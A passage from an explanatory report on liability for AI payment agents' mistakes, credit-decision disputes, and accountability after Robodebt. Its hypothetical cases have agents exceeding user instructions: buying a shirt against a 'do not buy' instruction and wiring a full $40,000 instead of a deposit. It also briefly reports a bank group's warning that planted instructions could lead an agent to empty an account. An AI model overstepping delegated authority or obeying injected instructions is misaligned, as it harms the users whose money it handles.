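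If she wins, the issuer credits her account, but in practice the merchant bears the loss. Goodwin warns merchants that customers who merely regret an agent's choice have a reason to claim they never accepted it. A shop that loses too many disputes can face penalties or lose the ability to take card payments. Target has changed its customer agreement to treat purchases made through AI agents as authorised by the customer, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026). That may help Target argue that a customer accepted the goods, but the card issuer must still investigate any dispute.

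### A $40,000 wire transfer

Larger payments often have weaker protection. Suppose a homeowner owes a builder a $4,000 deposit on a $40,000 contract. She tells her agent to "pay the builder", meaning the deposit, but the agent wires the full $40,000.

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in much the same form, governs wire transfers. The bank and the customer may agree in advance on a commercially reasonable security procedure for checking payment orders, such as a password followed by a code. Under Article 4A's main test, if the bank follows that procedure in good faith, the order generally binds the customer even if she never authorised it.

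The homeowner therefore pays first, and will probably have to recover the money herself. The bank must show that it followed the procedure, but even then she can escape liability by proving that the order did not come from anyone she had trusted with her payments, or from anyone who gained access through her. That is hard to prove when the agent logged in with her password.

Her best hope is the builder, who received $36,000 too early. An honest builder with money in the bank will probably return it. If the builder has spent it or gone bankrupt, she has no equivalent of a card dispute for getting it back.

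### A wrong trade

Suppose the agent has access to a brokerage account instead, and the homeowner tells it to put the $40,000 "somewhere safe until spring". The agent buys a share fund, which falls by 15%. She has lost $6,000, and the broker carried out the order exactly as the agent sent it.

The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) will not cover this loss. It pays customers of US brokers up to $500,000 each, including up to $250,000 for cash, when a broker fails and assets are missing. It does not cover a fall in an investment's value or bad advice.

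Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull all leave the investment risk of AI trading with the customer, according to a review of their terms by the comparison site Finder, published by Boston 25 News. At Robinhood, the customer assumes all risk for trades an agent makes, and the company does not supervise or audit the agent. Coinbase also offers a registered investment adviser, which has a legal duty to act in the customer's interest, but customers who use it must still approve each action and take full responsibility for trading.

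The platforms differ more in how much a mistake can cost. Robinhood gives the agent a separate account that the customer funds. If the homeowner had put only $5,000 there, the agent could not have invested the other $35,000. Coinbase also uses a separate account and lets customers cap the size of each trade. Webull connects agents directly to the main account, and its disclosures don't describe a separate account.

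To recover the $6,000, she would probably have to show that the broker itself did something wrong, such as placing a different order from the one it received. Robinhood's support staff can compare the user's instruction with what the agent did, which might help her show where the error happened. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, expects firms to have a framework for supervising or governing AI tools, but it did not write its rules for agents that outside companies supply. In June 2026 the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC who is accountable when an agent makes the decision. Boston 25 News found no report of a public reply.

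### What banks did in October and November 2026

Some banks blocked AI agents, which should prevent mistaken payments, and some changed their terms to make customers responsible for whatever an agent does. Several did both, because a bank cannot easily recognise an agent that logs in with a customer's password.

The table combines reports by the National Law Review, The Paypers and TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*:

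| Firm | Access for outside agents | Responsibility for what an agent does |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocked; read-only data through connectors such as Plaid | Customer |
| Citi | Blocked; limited read-only data | Customer, under terms updated in November |
| Bank of America | Limited; the bank wants a person to approve outgoing money | Customer, though the bank is still developing protocols on liability |
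| Wells Fargo | Allowed, but the bank may restrict it | Customer, under terms effective 24 November |
| PNC | November change concerned liability | Customer |
| Charles Schwab | Blocked; information-only connections in development | October statement concerned blocking |

JPMorgan Chase had put the risk on customers well before its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, announced the block on 13 October. The bank's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026), in a version dated 18 March, makes customers responsible for errors that result from an agent's "incorrect interpretation or implementation of your instructions" and for an agent that "exceeds the authority you gave it". These terms would cover nearly every agent mistake described so far, including the shirt and the builder's deposit. The bank adds that it will not automatically screen an agent's transactions for "predictability, practicality or appropriateness".

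The agreement's limits on the bank's liability apply only as far as the law permits, but customers who want to challenge them face practical obstacles. Unless the customer opted out within 60 days of accepting the agreement, either side can send a dispute to arbitration, except in small claims court, and the customer cannot join a class action. A thousand shoppers who each lost $28 and had not opted out would have to bring separate claims.

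JPMorgan has since tightened its terms. Durva More reports in *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable for AI agents' mistakes* that an update barring outside tools from using customers' login details took effect on 27 October. The National Law Review describes an updated agreement, effective 1 January 2027, that treats a customer who gives an agent access as having authorised everything the agent does.

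These terms seem to conflict with JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of Use*, which class the use of AI agents as a form of "unauthorized entry" to the bank's systems. A customer might ask how a payment can be authorised if the login was not. The bank can answer that these are separate permissions, since it decides who may enter its systems and the customer decides who may move her money.

Wells Fargo instead allows customers to use agents, but its new terms say they do so "at your own risk", according to the National Law Review. The bank's own summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), says more mildly that requests through an agent "may be treated as if they came directly from you".

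Citi's terms make customers responsible even if someone hacks an outside AI agent they use, MundoNow reports, while using Citi's own AI tools adds nothing to their liability. This gives customers a reason to prefer the bank's tools over a rival's, regardless of which makes fewer mistakes.

### Security, cheap deposits and the evidence of harm

The banks' security concerns have some basis. An agent with a customer's password has all of the customer's permissions and leaves no separate record of what it did. It also defeats a second login check, which is meant to confirm that the account holder is present. The Bank Policy Institute, a banking industry group, warns that an attacker could plant instructions that lead an agent to empty an account, according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*.

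Banks also have money at stake, because an agent could move customers' spare cash from US checking accounts, which pay about 0.1% on average, to accounts that pay between 3.3% and 5%. A household that keeps $4,000 in checking earns about $4 a year, but would earn $160 at 4%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, according to The Paypers. The chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, estimated that paying 3% on those deposits would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. He also warned that banks would lose a cheap source of money for loans.

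JPMorgan's conduct suggests that both motives matter. The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* reports that the bank is testing Smart Cash, its own tool that forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves money to earn more interest. The bank evidently accepts software that moves deposits when it controls the software. But it also blocks agents from shopping with its credit card numbers, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards*. A credit card purchase takes no deposits away from the bank, so fear of losing deposits cannot be the whole explanation.

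Evidence of actual losses is thin. Schwab said it blocks 10 to 20 attempts a week by agents to move client money, a small number for a large broker. IBTimes UK reports that a source familiar with Morgan Stanley, which also blocked agents, told Reuters the bank had not seen rogue agents in its systems. Axios reported in October that banks had found agents acting in customers' accounts. One of its reporters then told CBS News that many seemed to have entered with valid logins, though others may have lacked permission. The investor David Sacks argued that most of these cases involved customers sharing their passwords, which may break a bank's terms but is not a cyberattack. The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026) includes both the reporter's comments and Sacks's.

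The lack of reported losses does not show that agents are safe. Banks cannot count agents' mistakes if they cannot tell whether an agent or its user made a transaction. Customers also have less reason to report a loss if their bank has told them they must bear it.

### What the card networks add

The large card networks already go beyond federal law by cancelling the cardholder's liability for unauthorised payments and giving customers extra rights to reverse a charge. They fund this partly with the fees that merchants pay to accept cards. However, the liability protection does not help the shopper if her bank decides that her payment was authorised.

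Visa and Mastercard have also recently issued rules or guidance for agents. Visa requires a company that lets users pay through agents to register with the network. The company must verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction. If the company in the shirt case followed these rules, it would have a record of the "do not buy" instruction and a control that should have stopped the order. Goodwin notes that following the rules probably protects a company from network fines but does not stop its customers from suing.

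According to Kiplinger, American Express is the only credit card provider that protects customers against incorrect AI purchases, though Kiplinger does not give the conditions. American Express is also an approved connection in Meta's Muse, where users can grant, limit and withdraw an agent's access. The company can therefore offer to cover some mistakes while keeping some influence over how agents reach its cards.

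An agent might also pay outside the card networks. Some crypto and AI companies are building new payment systems, which may charge merchants less. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that an agent looking for the lowest price could choose one of these systems, and that Regulation E may not cover some crypto payments. The shopper might save a dollar on the shirt but lose her right to dispute the payment, without knowing that the agent had made that choice.

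### Should the AI provider pay?

A New York enforcement attorney argued in November that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Hill's *NY Enforcer Flags Product Liability Risk For AI Agent Makers* (2026) reports that a top New York enforcement attorney also warned agent makers that their terms of service might not fully protect them from lawsuits.

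There is a good practical case for this view. The provider holds the instruction, so it can check a customer's claim far more easily than a bank can. It can also change the software, whereas the shopper can only write a clearer instruction, and hers was already clear. Spreading the cost may be cheap too. Suppose an agent makes 10 million purchases a year at an average of $60, and one in a thousand is wrong:

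10,000 wrong purchases × $60 = $600,000 a year

Refunding every mistake in full would cost the provider 6 cents per purchase, even if it recovered nothing from the shops. At the same error rate, refunding mistaken $40,000 wires would cost $40 for each wire sent. A provider that had to pay for those mistakes would probably limit large transfers or require approval for them.

The case is weaker when it is unclear whether the agent exceeded its instructions. Goodwin describes an agent that books a flight meeting every condition the user set, but leaves the passenger one hour to clear customs, recheck bags and make the connection. The user says a usable ticket was an obvious condition, while the provider says the agent did as it was told. *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), a commentary by the UK law firm Ashfords, argues that making providers pay for every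 unexpected outcome could make useful automation uneconomic, but that making users bear the loss from every technically permitted payment would make agents hard to trust.

Enforcing a claim against a provider is also hard. Many online services require arbitration, and few people will pay a lawyer to recover $28. At least one large provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

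US officials have not settled who should bear the loss. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September that AI companies should be liable for what they build. But Rebekah Jurata, a nominee for a senior Treasury post, declined to take a position when a senator asked her who should answer for an unauthorised transfer by a rogue agent. The National Law Review reports that regulators have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions and indicated that the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying.

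Pending measures address access and evidence more than liability. The CFPB is reconsidering its rule on access to bank data, which could determine whether an agent can act as a customer's authorised representative. The AI AGENT Act, a Senate bill introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. Luitel points out that the bill would not expressly require those records to be linked to the shop's and the payment service's records. Google's system of signed payment mandates also does not determine who bears a loss.

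### The same mistakes in the UK and the EU

Under UK law, who bears the loss depends mainly on what happens at the moment of payment. Coyle explains in *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* that under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented in the form agreed with the bank. In practice, customers consent when they enter a PIN or use a fingerprint, even if an AI system chose the goods and filled in the details. A British shopper who approved the shirt on her phone without reading the screen would normally have to pay, whatever she had told the agent.

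If she approved nothing, her position is better than under Goodwin's reading of US law. The bank must prove that it authenticated the payment properly. If the rules required a strong check, such as a code and a fingerprint, and the bank did not apply one, it generally has to refund her. It can refuse to refund an unauthorised payment if it proves that she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. But if she gave the agent unrestricted use of her card and PIN, the payments may count as authorised. The Financial Ombudsman Service has taken that view of some customers who shared their card and PIN with other people.

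British credit cards also offer more protection than debit cards. Issuers commonly suspend or reverse a disputed charge while they investigate, so the customer does not have to pay first. With a debit card or bank transfer, the money has already left the customer's account, and they have to try to recover it through the card network, a complaint or a claim against the seller.

The UK also has a scheme for payments that customers authorised because someone deceived them, which Regulation E lacks. It shows how much can depend on who made the mistake:

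- If a fraudster sends the homeowner a fake builder's invoice and she pays it herself, the scheme may reimburse her.
- If the fake invoice deceives her agent, the result is uncertain. Coyle notes that the scheme's ideas of deception and reasonable care assume a human being.
- If the agent misreads a genuine invoice and pays an honest builder ten times the deposit, nobody has deceived anyone and the scheme does not apply.

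EU countries start from much the same test of consent as the UK, because the British regulations put an EU directive into UK law. EU law differs more from UK law on claims against the software's maker. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must implement by December 2026, makes suppliers of defective software and AI systems liable without proof of negligence. But it excludes pure economic loss, so it would not cover an agent sending €40,000 to the wrong account if the only harm is the missing money.

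The UK government asked in a July 2026 consultation whether its rules on authentication, consent and liability should change for payments by agents. Ashfords gives the example of an agent that misreads an update and pays a genuine invoice twice, a case the present rules handle badly. The second payment can pass every security check and stay within the user's permission, although no user would have wanted it.

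## How can a person discover and contest a wrong credit decision?

An account holder whose agent pays an invoice twice can find the second payment on a bank statement. A wrong credit decision is harder to notice because the applicant sees a refusal or a high interest rate that a correct decision could also have produced. The mistake may be in a file, score or calculation that is visible only to the lender or to a credit reporting agency, which collects records of people's borrowing and sells reports and scores to lenders.

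### A name on a sanctions list

In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car, and the dealer ran a credit check through TransUnion, one of the three big US credit agencies. The report carried an alert that his name was a "potential match" for a name on a Treasury list of people US businesses may not deal with, such as terrorists and drug traffickers. The dealer refused to sell to him, and his wife bought the car instead.

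At that time TransUnion compared only first and last names, according to Constitutional Law Reporter's *Supreme Court Limits Standing for Class-Action Suits Under FCRA*. If 500 Americans shared a name with one person on the list, who lived abroad, all 500 alerts would be wrong, however accurately the software compared the letters.

Ramirez learned of the alert only because the dealer told him. When he asked TransUnion for his file, it sent a copy without the alert. A separate letter mentioned the possible match but did not include the usual summary of his rights.

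He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts. A jury awarded them more than $60 million, which an appeals court cut to about $40 million, or roughly $4,900 each. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that most of the class could not recover damages in federal court. Federal courts hear claims only from people who have suffered a concrete injury, and a violation of a statute is not enough by itself.

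The majority compared the alerts with defamation to decide who had been injured. An insulting letter doesn't harm a person's reputation while it stays in the writer's desk drawer. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of the class to other businesses during the seven months that the case covered, so those people could sue over its careless matching. The other 6,332 had only faced a risk that it might send theirs, and a risk of harm that never materialises is not enough for damages (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2021). Only Ramirez could sue over TransUnion's confusing letters.

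The dissenting justices thought that Congress had given each person a right to careful handling of their file, and that a breach of that right was enough of an injury to sue. State courts do not have to follow the federal limit, so some of these claims may still succeed there. But the ruling gives agencies less reason to look for errors in files that no lender has bought yet. A person who finds such an error can have it corrected, but probably can't get damages in federal court.

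### Three weeks of wrong scores

Equifax, another of the three big agencies, made an error that people could not have found even by reading their files. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) traces it to a code change on 17 March 2022, on a server that calculated credit scores. Test code got into the live system, and some calculations then measured time from a fixed date instead of the current one. Equifax corrected this on 8 April.

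A wrong date can lower a borrower's score. Suppose a scoring model penalises any late payment in the past 24 months, but counts back from a fixed date of 1 January 2022 instead of the application date. A borrower who paid late on 1 February 2020 applies for a loan on 20 March 2022. The late payment is more than 25 months old and should no longer count, but the model treats it as 23 months old and still deducts points.

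Equifax found that the error lowered the scores of more than 600,000 people by at least ten points, including 139,000 whose scores fell by at least 25. The company had earlier said that fewer than 300,000 people's scores changed by 25 points or more, a count that presumably includes increases. The CFPB concluded that thousands of people may have received worse credit terms as a result.

The cost to any one of them could be large. On a five-year car loan of $30,000, the monthly payment is about $594 at 7% interest and $623 at 9%. A borrower charged 9% instead of 7% because of the error would pay about $1,720 more over the life of the loan.

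The penalties and settlements are small by comparison. The CFPB ordered Equifax to pay $15 million, which also covered years of poor dispute handling. According to National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*, New York settled for $725,000 over about 76,000 residents' scores, which is less than $10 a person. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that Equifax has agreed to a $100 million class settlement, which a judge will consider for final approval on 22 January 2027. About 4 million people may qualify. Before legal fees, each claimant would get $25 if all of them claimed, or $500 if one in twenty did. Equifax denies wrongdoing.

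The company has also said that the underlying information in people's credit files did not change. A rejected applicant who ordered a copy of their file that March would therefore have found nothing wrong with it.

### Reasons and disputes in US law

Two federal laws can help a refused applicant. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act mainly prohibits discrimination, but it also requires lenders to explain refusals. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of a refusal. It must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. "You did not meet our internal standards" is not specific enough, nor is "your score was too low". However, the official commentary lets the lender name a factor without saying how or why it counted against the applicant.

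If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to name the agency that supplied the report and disclose any credit score it used, along with the main factors that lowered the score. The applicant then has 60 days to request a free copy of the report, and can dispute any errors in it.

The agency has 30 days to investigate a dispute, or 45 if the consumer sends more information during those 30 days. It must consider all relevant information the consumer submits, and correct or delete anything it finds inaccurate or cannot verify.

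Equifax handles about 765,000 disputes a month, and the CFPB found that it had mishandled many of them since at least October 2017. A consumer who disputed a debt online had to choose from a short menu of descriptions, which covered less than a quarter of the codes Equifax used internally. Equifax then sent one or two codes, with any documents attached, to the company that had reported the debt. That company answered with a two-digit code meaning, in effect, "correct", "change it" or "delete it". Equifax nearly always followed that answer, even when the consumer's documents contradicted it, so the company that may have made the mistake usually decided whether there had been one.

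Equifax's staff did not read most of the documents that consumers uploaded. If someone disputed the same item more than twice in 90 days, Equifax's policy was to presume that the later disputes were frivolous unless they contained new information. A debt that Equifax had deleted could reappear when the creditor sold it, because the software did not recognise the new owner's entry as the same debt. In March 2022, a separate coding error duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 files.

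Equifax accepted the order without admitting or denying these findings. The order required it to review illogical answers and documents properly, so the process may have improved since.

### Reasons from complex models

A lender with a simple rule can easily give a reason for a refusal. When a model combines hundreds of facts, no single fact explains a refusal, so the lender uses a second program to estimate how much each one mattered. The estimate depends on who the applicant is compared with. Her main weakness may be her income if she is compared with the average successful applicant, or her card balances if she is compared with someone who barely passed. Both reasons are defensible, but she would respond to them differently.

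The CFPB advised in 2022 that lenders must give specific reasons even if they say their model is too complex to explain. In 2023 it added that they may not pick the closest reason on the regulator's sample form if the real reason was something else. The bureau has since become much less willing to defend its earlier positions. In a discussion summarised by the law firm Ballard Spahr, two former CFPB officials criticise the bureau's wholesale withdrawal of guidance and enforcement actions under the Trump administration.

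But guidance only interprets the law. The Act and Regulation B still require lenders to give specific and accurate reasons, and neither exempts complex models. Lenders have the same duty in 2026 as before, though they probably face less federal pressure to meet it.

### When a score counts as a decision in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers every part of a credit decision that uses personal data, whoever holds the data. People can ask for a copy of their data and have errors corrected. Article 22 adds that nobody should be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. A lender that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person put their case, contest the decision and have a human intervene. People subject to solely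 automated decisions of this kind can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Credit scoring exposed a gap in these rights. In Germany, a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, reported a poor score for her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but would not disclose what information it had used or how it had weighted that information. It argued that only the lender had made a decision, but the lender could hardly explain a score that SCHUFA had calculated.

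In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant a loan. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. The Court of Justice did not say how much weaker the link between score and refusal could be, so an agency whose customers treat its score as one factor among several may still fall outside Article 22.

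The next dispute was over how much an agency must explain. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria suggested that she could not afford it. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be.

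A newer EU directive on consumer credit goes further in one respect. From November 2026, consumers can ask for a human explanation and review of any credit assessment that involves automated processing, even if a person made the final decision. The directive does not cover mortgages.

### The AI Act's duties and their delay

The EU's AI Act classes most systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, but not those that detect fraud. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep logs and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Lenders must feed in relevant data, assign competent staff to oversight, assess the effects on people's rights and tell applicants that they use the system. The Act also entitles people to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, unless other EU law already does.

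The EU AI Act's high-risk duties for credit scoring were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt from most of the duties until their makers change the design significantly. The Act may not cover the simplest software, because its definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people.

### Looser rules in Britain, new ones in Colorado

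The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed most of its protection against fully automated decisions. Lenders may now make these decisions more freely, provided they don't rely on sensitive data such as health records. They must still tell applicants about the decision and let them respond, contest it and ask for human intervention.

Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers lending. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, would have let applicants see every input about them and any resulting score or prediction. If an applicant corrected an input, the lender would have to redo the decision. A lender that could not explain how its system had influenced the decision would be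 breaking the law.

Colorado revised the draft in October and adopted final rules in November, so these details may have changed. According to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, the final rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, and set out when a company can decline a request for human review. The state cannot enforce any of this yet because the AI company xAI is challenging the law. Enforcement must wait until 14 days after a court rules on a motion that xAI is expected to file, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026).

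Business groups consider the rules rushed. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months to comply and for a cost estimate, which the state had not published. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

### One refusal under each set of rules

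A nurse earns $2,400 every two weeks, which is $62,400 a year or $5,200 a month. She applies for a loan. With the new repayments, her debts would cost her $1,300 a month, and the lender refuses anyone whose debts would take more than 40% of income. She should pass easily:

$1,300 ÷ $5,200 = 25%

But her payroll record has a field called "pay", and the lender's software treats the figure in it as monthly:

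$1,300 ÷ $2,400 = 54%

The software refuses her. What she could learn depends on where she lives (with the same figures in pounds or euros):

| Rules | What she could learn | Would it reveal the error? |
|---|---|---|
| US: Equal Credit Opportunity Act | "Excessive obligations in relation to income" | It gives a hint |
| US: Fair Credit Reporting Act | What any credit report says about her | No, if the report is correct |
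| EU: GDPR | Her recorded income and how it affected the result | Probably, if she asks |
| EU: AI Act, from December 2027 | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Perhaps |
| UK: 2025 rules and data access rights | Her recorded income and information about the decision | Probably, if she asks |
| Colorado: August draft | Every input about her and the result | Probably, if she asks |

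The American notice would be accurate, since the software did refuse her because of her debts and income. She knows what she earns and might suspect a mistake, but a person with real money worries could easily believe the notice. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not require the lender to show her the $2,400 figure or to reconsider.

A credit report would help her only if the error were in the report. If a payroll data agency had wrongly labelled her pay as monthly, she could dispute the label and have it fixed. But here the agency's record is right and the lender misread it, so she would find nothing in the report to dispute. The people whom Equifax scored wrongly were in much the same position.

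Under the GDPR, the most useful answer would be the kind the Court of Justice suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case: "We recorded your monthly income as €2,400. With €3,250 or more, you would have passed." She would see the mistake immediately. Being told only that income and existing debts were the main factors would help her no more than the American notice. Even a full copy of her data might not help if it listed her income only as "pay: 2400", because she would read that as her fortnightly pay and see no error.

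Colorado's August draft dealt with this last problem by requiring lenders to explain internal codes that an ordinary consumer would not understand. Its provision for human review was less reliable. In one of the draft's examples, a shop's software refuses a customer a store card. The reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the minimum, but does not have to look at the underlying evidence. A reviewer who treated the nurse's case the same way would see a ratio of 54% and a limit of 40%, and uphold the refusal. To prevent that, the nurse would first have to spot the wrong income and point it out.

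Most of these rights depend on the applicant asking. Suppose the software misreads the pay of 1,000 people, one in ten asks for their data, and half of those notice the error. Only 50 people get a new decision. Lenders have a general duty under the GDPR to keep personal data accurate, so a lender that learned of the fault should correct the other 950 records too, but those applicants would have little chance of finding out whether it had.

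### Trade secrets and gaming

Lenders and credit agencies have two main objections to explaining more. The first is that a good scoring model is expensive to build, and rivals could copy it from detailed explanations. In the nurse's case, a rival could work out the 40% limit from a handful of answers like the one above. Copying a complex model would take far more answers, but a rival could collect thousands.

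This objection is strongest against disclosing formulas and weights, which the nurse does not need. Telling her that the lender recorded her monthly income as $2,400 gives a competitor nothing to copy. The Court of Justice ruled in the Dun & Bradstreet case that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on disclosure in such cases. Colorado's draft was weaker because it let companies withhold trade secrets and required them to tell the consumer only that they had done so.

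The second objection is that applicants will game the system. Some of what lenders call gaming is harmless. A person who pays off her high card balances after learning that they count against her has become a safer borrower. But a person who moves the debt to a relative's card for a month only looks safer. The problem is worst when a model relies on facts that correlate with repayment but don't affect it. If applying for a loan at 3 a.m. lowers a score, applicants who learn this will wait until morning, and the lender will lose a useful signal. But a night-shift worker who was denied a loan because of when she applied has good reason to want to know.

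Nobody can game a system by correcting a real mistake if the lender checks the correction. The nurse can prove her pay with two payslips. The risk of gaming is therefore a reason for the lender to ask for evidence and keep some details of the model confidential, but it does not justify hiding what the lender believes about her.

The objection is strongest when the system is looking for criminals, who would use any explanation to avoid detection. Lawmakers have largely accepted this. The AI Act's high-risk list leaves out fraud detection, and Colorado's law excludes fraud prevention and sanctions compliance, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). Colorado's new rights might therefore not cover an alert like the one that stopped Ramirez from buying a car.

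## Who is held to account when these systems fail?

A lender that corrects the nurse's recorded pay may give her the loan, but the correction doesn't hold anyone to account for the error. Holding someone to account can mean making them pay for the harm or imposing a penalty such as a fine, a demotion or a prosecution. After the welfare failures in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands, governments paid large sums of public money, but few individuals faced a penalty.

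### What the Robodebt settlements paid for

The Australian government stopped defending its averaging method in November 2019, in a test case over Deanna Amato's debt of A$2,754. According to Victoria Legal Aid, the government had added a penalty fee when she did not answer letters it was sending to her old address, then seized her tax refund before she knew the debt existed. The government conceded that the calculation was unlawful, and the Federal Court made orders that both sides had agreed to.

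A class action that began the same month ended in 2021 with what is usually called a A$1.8 billion settlement. Most of that was not compensation, as the figures from the Federal Court of Australia show:

| Part of the settlement | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cancelled debts that the government had not collected | about A$1,012m |
| Refunds of money it had collected | about A$751m |
| New money, including legal costs | A$112m |

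The government had already promised the cancellations and refunds. The new money came to about A$284 for each of the roughly 394,000 people who qualified, before legal costs. It mostly compensated them for the time they had gone without their own money.

The government admitted no liability. The judge thought ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but saw little evidence that they actually knew the scheme was unlawful. He remarked that a blunder is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

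The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of documents that made this harder to believe. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned that averaging might not fit the law, which required actual fortnightly income. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 noted that the plan would need new legislation. By early March, the proposal for cabinet said no new legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the government would assess income the same way as before.

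These documents supported a more serious claim, misfeasance in public office, which is much harder to prove than carelessness. To win, the claimants would have had to prove that officials acted beyond their powers, that they knew this or were recklessly indifferent to it, that they knew of or recklessly ignored the likely harm, and that harm followed.

The government settled before a trial. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) set aside the 2021 approval and approved the further A$548.5 million. He called Robodebt "a fiasco in public administration". He thought that if the claimants had proved misfeasance, the government would have struggled to avoid paying for it, because the officials were doing their jobs and cabinet had approved the programme. But no court has decided what any of them knew.

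Of the new sum, A$475 million is for compensation, and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. People from whom the government took money for debts based wholly on averaging can choose a fixed A$1,750 without proving any loss. People who never paid can get A$1,000 if they show the demand harmed them. Those who want more can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives mid-2028 as the expected start of the individually assessed payments, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

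About 125,000 people registered for a share of the compensation, according to The New Daily, although the government had made unlawful demands of about 433,000 people. Any money left over goes back to the government.

The New Daily puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure seems to combine the cancelled debts, the refunds and both payouts. If so, about A$1 billion of it is money the government never had and had no right to claim, and A$751 million belonged to the people who got it back. The government paid about A$660 million in new money, including what went to lawyers and administrators.

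### Two corruption findings and no prosecutions

The Royal Commission referred five senior public servants and Scott Morrison to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). Morrison was the minister for social services when cabinet approved the scheme, and later became prime minister.

The watchdog at first declined to investigate. The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals* quotes its June 2024 explanation that it was unlikely to find significant new evidence. It reversed the decision after its inspector criticised how its head had handled a conflict of interest, and it began a new investigation without him in April 2025.

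In March 2026, NACC (2026) announced that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services while they prepared the cabinet proposal in 2015. In 2017, Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The other four, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

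The watchdog, NACC, did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. It said there was not enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, because criminal courts cannot use key admissions people made during the investigation. An inquiry that can compel answers may therefore establish what happened but leave prosecutors without enough evidence they can use in court.

Both corruption findings concern what an official told other people about the scheme, not the decision to bill people based on an average. The watchdog examined particular events in 2015, 2017 and 2018, so clearing the other four did not mean it approved of how they had run or supervised Robodebt.

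The two inquiries differed on Morrison's conduct. The Royal Commission found that he had allowed cabinet to be misled. In his *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison welcomed the new NACC report as clearing him of that allegation.

The watchdog took evidence in private, partly because publicity might harm a later prosecution. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* objects that New South Wales has convicted prominent politicians who had first given evidence at public corruption hearings. The watchdog's concern was sensible, but holding the hearings in private did not help in this case because no prosecution followed. Its published report names the people involved, which is a penalty of a kind. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) reports that Felicity de Somerville,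 whose bank account Centrelink took A$11,500 from without warning, called the decision not to seek charges "grossly disappointing".

The public service also ran its own disciplinary process, which eventually found that 12 current and former officials had breached their code of conduct. Serving officials could face anything from a reprimand to a demotion, but the service could not demote or fine people who had already left.

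### Michigan and the Netherlands

In Michigan, people wrongly accused of fraud argued that the state had taken their money without due process. The US Constitution requires a state to give people notice and a chance to be heard before it takes their property, and Michigan's constitution has a similar guarantee.

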